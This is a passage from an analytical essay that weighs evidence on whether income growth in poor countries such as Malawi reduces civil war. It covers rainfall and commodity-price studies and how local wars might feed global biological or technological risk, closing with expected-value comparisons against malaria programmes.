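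A drop in growth of five percentage points raised the chance of conflict in the following year by more than 12 percentage points, or nearly half the average rate. The effect was about the same in richer and more democratic African countries as in the others, although Miguel and colleagues had expected democracies to be better at handling a bad year through negotiation.

The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range from about 2 to 24 percentage points. Even that range may be too narrow, because rainfall predicts African growth only weakly (the F-statistic, the usual measure of this, is 4.5, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10). The method also assumes that rain affects war only through income. If heavy rain made roads impassable, for example, it could prevent fighting without making anyone richer. Miguel and colleagues tried to rule out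 such effects, but nobody can test for all of them.

Ciccone (2011), in a comment also titled *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, objected to the use of year-to-year changes in rainfall because rainfall tends to return to normal after an unusual year. Suppose a country gets 1,000 millimetres of rain, then 1,300, then 1,000 again, and a war starts in the fourth year. The third year looks bad because rainfall fell by 23%, but it was a normal year that followed an unusually wet one.

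Ciccone found that conflict in the original data was more likely two years after high rainfall, and not significantly more likely one year after low rainfall. When he extended the data to 2009, he found no robust link between rain and conflict.

Miguel and Satyanath (2011) replied in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* that the original result hardly changes if they use the amount of rain instead of the change from the previous year. The p-value was 0.053, so a result at least this strong would appear about 5% of the time if growth had no effect. They also defended using changes, because people may react more to earning less than last year than to a low income they are used to. They found that rainfall stopped predicting African growth after 1999, perhaps because other industries had grown faster than farming. Rain could therefore lose its link with war even if income still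 mattered.

The reply is persuasive about the years after 1999, but it also means that researchers cannot use rainfall to estimate how growth affects conflict in Africa today. Miguel and Satyanath acknowledged that newer versions of the conflict and rainfall data do not closely match the older ones, and that results can depend on the version. The rainfall studies give some reason to think that bad years cause conflict, but the figure of 12 points is too unreliable to use in a forecast.

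### Comparing a country with its own past

Poor countries might have more civil wars because something in their history both causes wars and keeps them poor. Djankov and Reynal-Querol (2010) tested this in *Poverty and Civil War* using country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time and so remove the influence of differences between countries that stay constant. With this method, the link between income and civil war disappeared.

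It also disappeared when they compared different countries while allowing for population density in 1500 and death rates among early European settlers. Economists often use settler deaths as a clue to the kind of colony Europeans founded, because Europeans tended to build courts and protect property where settlers could survive, and more often just extracted wealth elsewhere. In an earlier paper, *The colonial origins of Civil War* (2007), Djankov and Reynal-Querol found that countries with good legal institutions had much less civil war, and that income made no further difference.

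Brückner (2011), in *Country Fixed Effects and Unit Roots*, replied that the test should use changes in income instead of its level. In that version of the test, falling income was again associated with more civil war, even within the same country. *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War* reports that with fixed effects, the average link between income and civil war disappears for the world as a whole but remains strong in Sub-Saharan Africa. Both findings can be right, because including many rich countries can hide an effect that exists in poor ones. Growth in Switzerland, for example, can hardly reduce a risk of civil war that is already close to zero.

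Comparisons within a country are the relevant ones for judging what an extra billion dollars would do in Malawi, because the money cannot change the country's colonial history. The differences between rich and poor countries in Fearon and Laitin's table therefore probably exaggerate the effect of growth on civil war. World trends are another reason not to expect too much from growth. Output per person is far higher than in the mid-twentieth century, yet the Peace Research Institute Oslo counted 61 armed conflicts involving a government in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946.

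### Better wages and richer prizes

Growth can affect a person's decision to fight in two opposite ways. If wages rise, a recruit gives up more income by joining an armed group. Economists call this lost income the opportunity cost of fighting. But growth can also increase what an armed group can steal or control, which makes fighting more profitable.

Suppose a farm worker earns $3 a day and a militia offers $4. If the price of coffee rises and farm wages go up to $5, the militia loses its recruits. If the price of oil rises instead, farm wages may stay at $3, because an oil field employs few people. But the local government collects more oil revenue, and a militia that can extort some of it might raise its offer to $6. (The wages are invented.)

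Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas compared municipalities during the civil war in Colombia, which exports both coffee and oil. When coffee prices fell sharply in the late 1990s, violence rose more in places that grew a lot of coffee. When oil prices rose, violence increased more in the oil region. All these places had the same national government and colonial history, so neither can explain why violence rose more in some than in others.

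Evidence from whole countries is less clear. For *Economic Shocks and Conflict* (2014), Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman collected more data on export prices than earlier researchers had. They concluded that price shocks don't affect whether new conflicts break out, even in high-risk countries. Ciccone used their data in *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak* (2020) and reached the opposite conclusion.

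The disagreement is about how much weight to give each product. If coffee makes up half of a country's exports, a fall in coffee prices should count for more than a fall in copper prices. Bazzi and Blattman updated the weights each year from recent exports. Ciccone kept them fixed, because farmers and companies may change what they export when they expect a war, and because many of the yearly figures for poor countries are guesses based on other years.

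The two sets of results are closer than the conclusions suggest. With Bazzi and Blattman's weights, a 10% fall in export prices in Sub-Saharan Africa raises the chance of a new civil war by a total of about 1.4 percentage points over that year and the next two, but this is not statistically significant. With fixed weights, the increase is between 1.8 and 2.3 points and is significant. Fixed weights seem the better choice, but significance can still depend on which fixed weights are used. In a wider group of developing countries since 1957, the result is significant with one set but not with another.

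Ciccone found a significant effect for farm, forest and fishery products but none for minerals and oil. This fits the comparison between wages and prizes, since farming employs many people who might otherwise fight.

Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, combined 46 natural experiments in which world prices changed for reasons outside the producers' control. On average, price changes made no difference to conflict, but the effect depended on the commodity. Higher prices for crops that need a lot of labour reduced conflict, while higher prices for oil, and for minerals that people can dig up by hand and smuggle, increased it. The pattern for crops is weaker for the outbreak of the largest wars, and economists were still debating the reason in late 2025.

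The source of an extra billion dollars therefore matters at least as much as the amount. The money probably makes conflict slightly less likely if Malawian farmers earn it from tobacco and tea, but it could make conflict more likely if it comes from a mine whose revenue goes to a few officials. Collier and Hoeffler estimate that the risk of civil war is highest, at about 22%, when exports of raw materials are worth a third of a country's output, compared with 1% in a country that exports none. Cash sent directly to poor households should affect conflict more like a good harvest than an oil boom, provided armed groups do not take it.

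### Violence that peaks at middle incomes

Forms of instability other than civil war do not fall steadily as a country grows richer. Walter Enders, Gary Hoover and Todd Sandler (2016), in *The Changing Nonlinear Relationship between Income and Terrorism*, found that terrorist attacks were most concentrated in middle-income countries. This held for both attacks by locals on local targets and attacks involving foreigners. This may be because people in the poorest countries lack the means to organise attacks, while rich countries have effective police.

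After the early 1990s, however, the peak in terrorism moved towards poorer countries as religious and nationalist groups overtook left-wing ones. The *Global Terrorism Index 2025*, from the Institute for Economics and Peace, reports that more than half of all deaths from terrorism in 2024 occurred in the Sahel, a region south of the Sahara that includes some of the world's poorest countries. Because the peak moved this far within a few decades, it probably depends on which movements are active as well as on income.

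Disputes between states seem to follow a similar curve. Charles Boehmer and David Sobek (2005) found in *Violent Adolescence* that countries at middle levels of development were the most likely to get into military disputes between 1870 and 1992. Very poor states can rarely afford to send an army abroad. Rich states can, but an economy based on services and knowledge gains little from conquering land. A country in between may have both a capable army and an economy that still depends on land and minerals. Singh and Way found a similar curve for nuclear weapons programmes.

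Growth could make a country more peaceful by making it democratic, but the evidence for this is also weak. Rich countries are much more often democracies than poor ones. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared found that the link disappeared when they compared each country with its own past. They suggest that some countries set out long ago on a path to both wealth and democracy, and others on a path to neither. China, for example, has grown much richer without becoming democratic.

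Even if growth did bring democracy, the transition could be dangerous. Fearon and Laitin found that, after accounting for income, democracies were no less likely than dictatorships to have a civil war. Governments that mixed features of both had about 68% higher odds of a new war than full dictatorships, and recent political upheaval raised the odds by a similar amount.

On balance, growth probably makes the poorest countries somewhat less likely to have a civil war, especially if it raises the wages of ordinary workers. But it could make terrorism and disputes with other states more likely for a while as these countries approach middle income, which is also roughly when they can afford advanced biological laboratories.

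### How a local war could become a global problem

A civil war in a poor country could affect global technological risk in several ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

War's effect on disease control is the best documented. In 2018, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had two outbreaks of Ebola, a virus that often kills about half the people it infects. The first, in the fairly peaceful province of Équateur, ended in July after 54 cases and 33 deaths. The second began a week later in North Kivu, where dozens of armed groups were fighting. It lasted almost two years, with 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths. The same health ministry and the World Health Organization responded to both outbreaks with the same new vaccine. In North Kivu, attackers burned treatment centres and killed health workers, and vaccination teams often had to stop work. The province is also more crowded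 than most of Équateur, so war does not explain the whole difference.

The second outbreak still remained almost entirely inside the country, because Ebola spreads mainly through close contact with the sick. An engineered virus that spread through the air would reach other countries even in peacetime. If it first appeared in a war zone, the world might lose days or weeks of warning. But somebody who wanted to start a pandemic would have little reason to do so there, and laboratory accidents are more likely where there are more laboratories. Peace in Malawi would improve global defences mainly against natural diseases and against engineered ones that arrived from elsewhere.

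War can also give armed groups a haven where the police can't interfere with their work. Al-Qaeda used Afghanistan this way to pursue biological weapons before the American invasion in 2001. Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian member with an American degree in biochemistry, worked on anthrax at a laboratory near Kandahar, but he apparently never obtained a strain that would have made a good weapon. Islamic State had more success with chemical weapons. After it captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, it took over the university's laboratories, and it later attacked people with mustard agent.

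Mosul was a more useful haven than Afghanistan because Iraq had once been rich enough to build a good university there. In Afghanistan, al-Qaeda had privacy but almost no equipment, and it had to find its scientists abroad. So the most worrying haven is a country that has acquired laboratories and trained people before its government loses control. This can happen without a war, as it did in the Soviet Union. Terrorist groups can also carry out attacks in peaceful countries, as Aum Shinrikyo did in Japan.

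Sudan had a narrower version of this problem in April 2023, when fighters occupied the national public health laboratory in Khartoum and forced out the technicians. The laboratory held samples of measles, polio and cholera. The World Health Organization warned of a huge biological risk, though no known epidemic followed.

It is harder to see how a haven would add to the danger from AI. Someone misusing a downloaded model needs a computer and electricity, which are easier to find in a peaceful city than in a war zone. Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and a reliable power supply, so no armed group could do it in secret in the Sahel. The idea that wars in poor countries make AI more dangerous by creating havens is conjecture, and not very plausible.

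Foreign powers often take sides in civil wars, which can bring them into conflict with each other. Kristian Gleditsch, Idean Salehyan and Kenneth Schultz (2008), in *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*, found that countries with a civil war are substantially more likely to have military disputes with other states, usually about the war itself. In Syria, Turkey shot down a Russian warplane in 2015 and American forces killed Russian mercenaries in 2018, though neither clash led to a wider war.

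There is less evidence for what would have to happen next. A crisis between nuclear powers might plausibly lead them to deploy untested AI weapons or abandon talks about AI safety, but no such case has occurred. The rivalry between the United States and China is also mainly about chips, trade and Taiwan, so a war in southern Africa would probably affect it very little.

The link with international agreements is the most speculative. A government at war has few officials to spare for treaties on biological weapons. Countries outside the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, have included Somalia, Haiti, Chad and Syria, but also Israel, which is rich and has a strong state. In May 2025, the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States did not take part because it was leaving the organisation.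 Poor countries mainly wanted a promise of vaccines in return for sharing samples of new viruses, and rich countries could promise that without waiting for any country's economy to grow. An agreement on advanced AI would depend even more on a few countries at the frontier of the technology.

### How the local and global benefits compare

An extra billion dollars a year would raise Malawi's output by roughly 8%, or about $45 per person. For a country at the income of the poorest tenth in Fearon and Laitin's data, an 8% rise lowers the chance of a civil war within ten years by about 0.26 percentage points, from a starting level of 18%. The studies that compare each country with its own past suggest that this estimate may be too large. Malawi has had no civil war since independence in 1964, so its real risk is probably below 18%.

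If the war would kill 50,000 people, an invented figure, the extra income prevents about 130 expected deaths over the decade. GiveWell has estimated that the best malaria programmes prevent a death for roughly $5,000. If Malawi spent 1% of the extra money on programmes that good, it would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year, or 20,000 over the decade. Reducing the risk of war is therefore a small part of what the money could do for Malawians.

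The global benefit depends on the chance, q, that a civil war in Malawi would lead to a catastrophe that kills everyone. With about eight billion people in the world, the expected number of deaths prevented is

0.0026 × q × 8 billion ≈ 21 million × q.

| Chance that the war causes a global catastrophe (q) | Expected deaths prevented worldwide over ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 21,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,100 |
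| 1 in 160,000 | 130 |
| 1 in 1 million | 21 |

The global benefit matches the benefit of the malaria programmes only if q is about one in 1,000. It matches the local benefit of peace if q is one in 160,000. None of the more than one hundred civil wars since 1945 has caused a global catastrophe, which rules out a high q but is too little evidence to choose between the rows of the table. Since Malawi has no nuclear weapons, no high-security laboratories and no great power competing for control of it, one in 1,000 looks much too high. The local benefit is therefore probably much larger than the global one, at least if we count only people alive today. Counting future people, as Beckstead does, could make the global benefit larger than that of the malaria programmes even in the last row.

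Even a very small q could matter for the choice between growth in Malawi and growth in the United States. Moving a billion dollars of output a year from the United States to Malawi for ten years would delay the world's research by about an hour in total. If the delay is harmful, and the hazard rate is again 0.1% a year, that hour adds about a one-in-nine-million chance of catastrophe. Greater stability in Malawi would outweigh the delay if q is above roughly one in 24,000, but nobody knows whether it is.

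The result could be different in a poor country that already has dangerous technology. Pakistan has about 250 million people, so an extra billion dollars comes to $4 each. By Fearon and Laitin's estimate, that would reduce the odds of a civil war by less than a tenth as much as in Malawi. But Pakistan has nuclear weapons and many trained biologists, and armed groups operate on its territory. In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, the Pakistani government denied involvement, and the two nuclear powers attacked each other with missiles and drones for four days in May. A collapse of order in Pakistan could easily be more than ten times as dangerous for the world as one in Malawi, enough to make up for the smaller effect of each dollar on stability. Much would depend on who received the money, because Pakistan's government could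 spend some of it on weapons.
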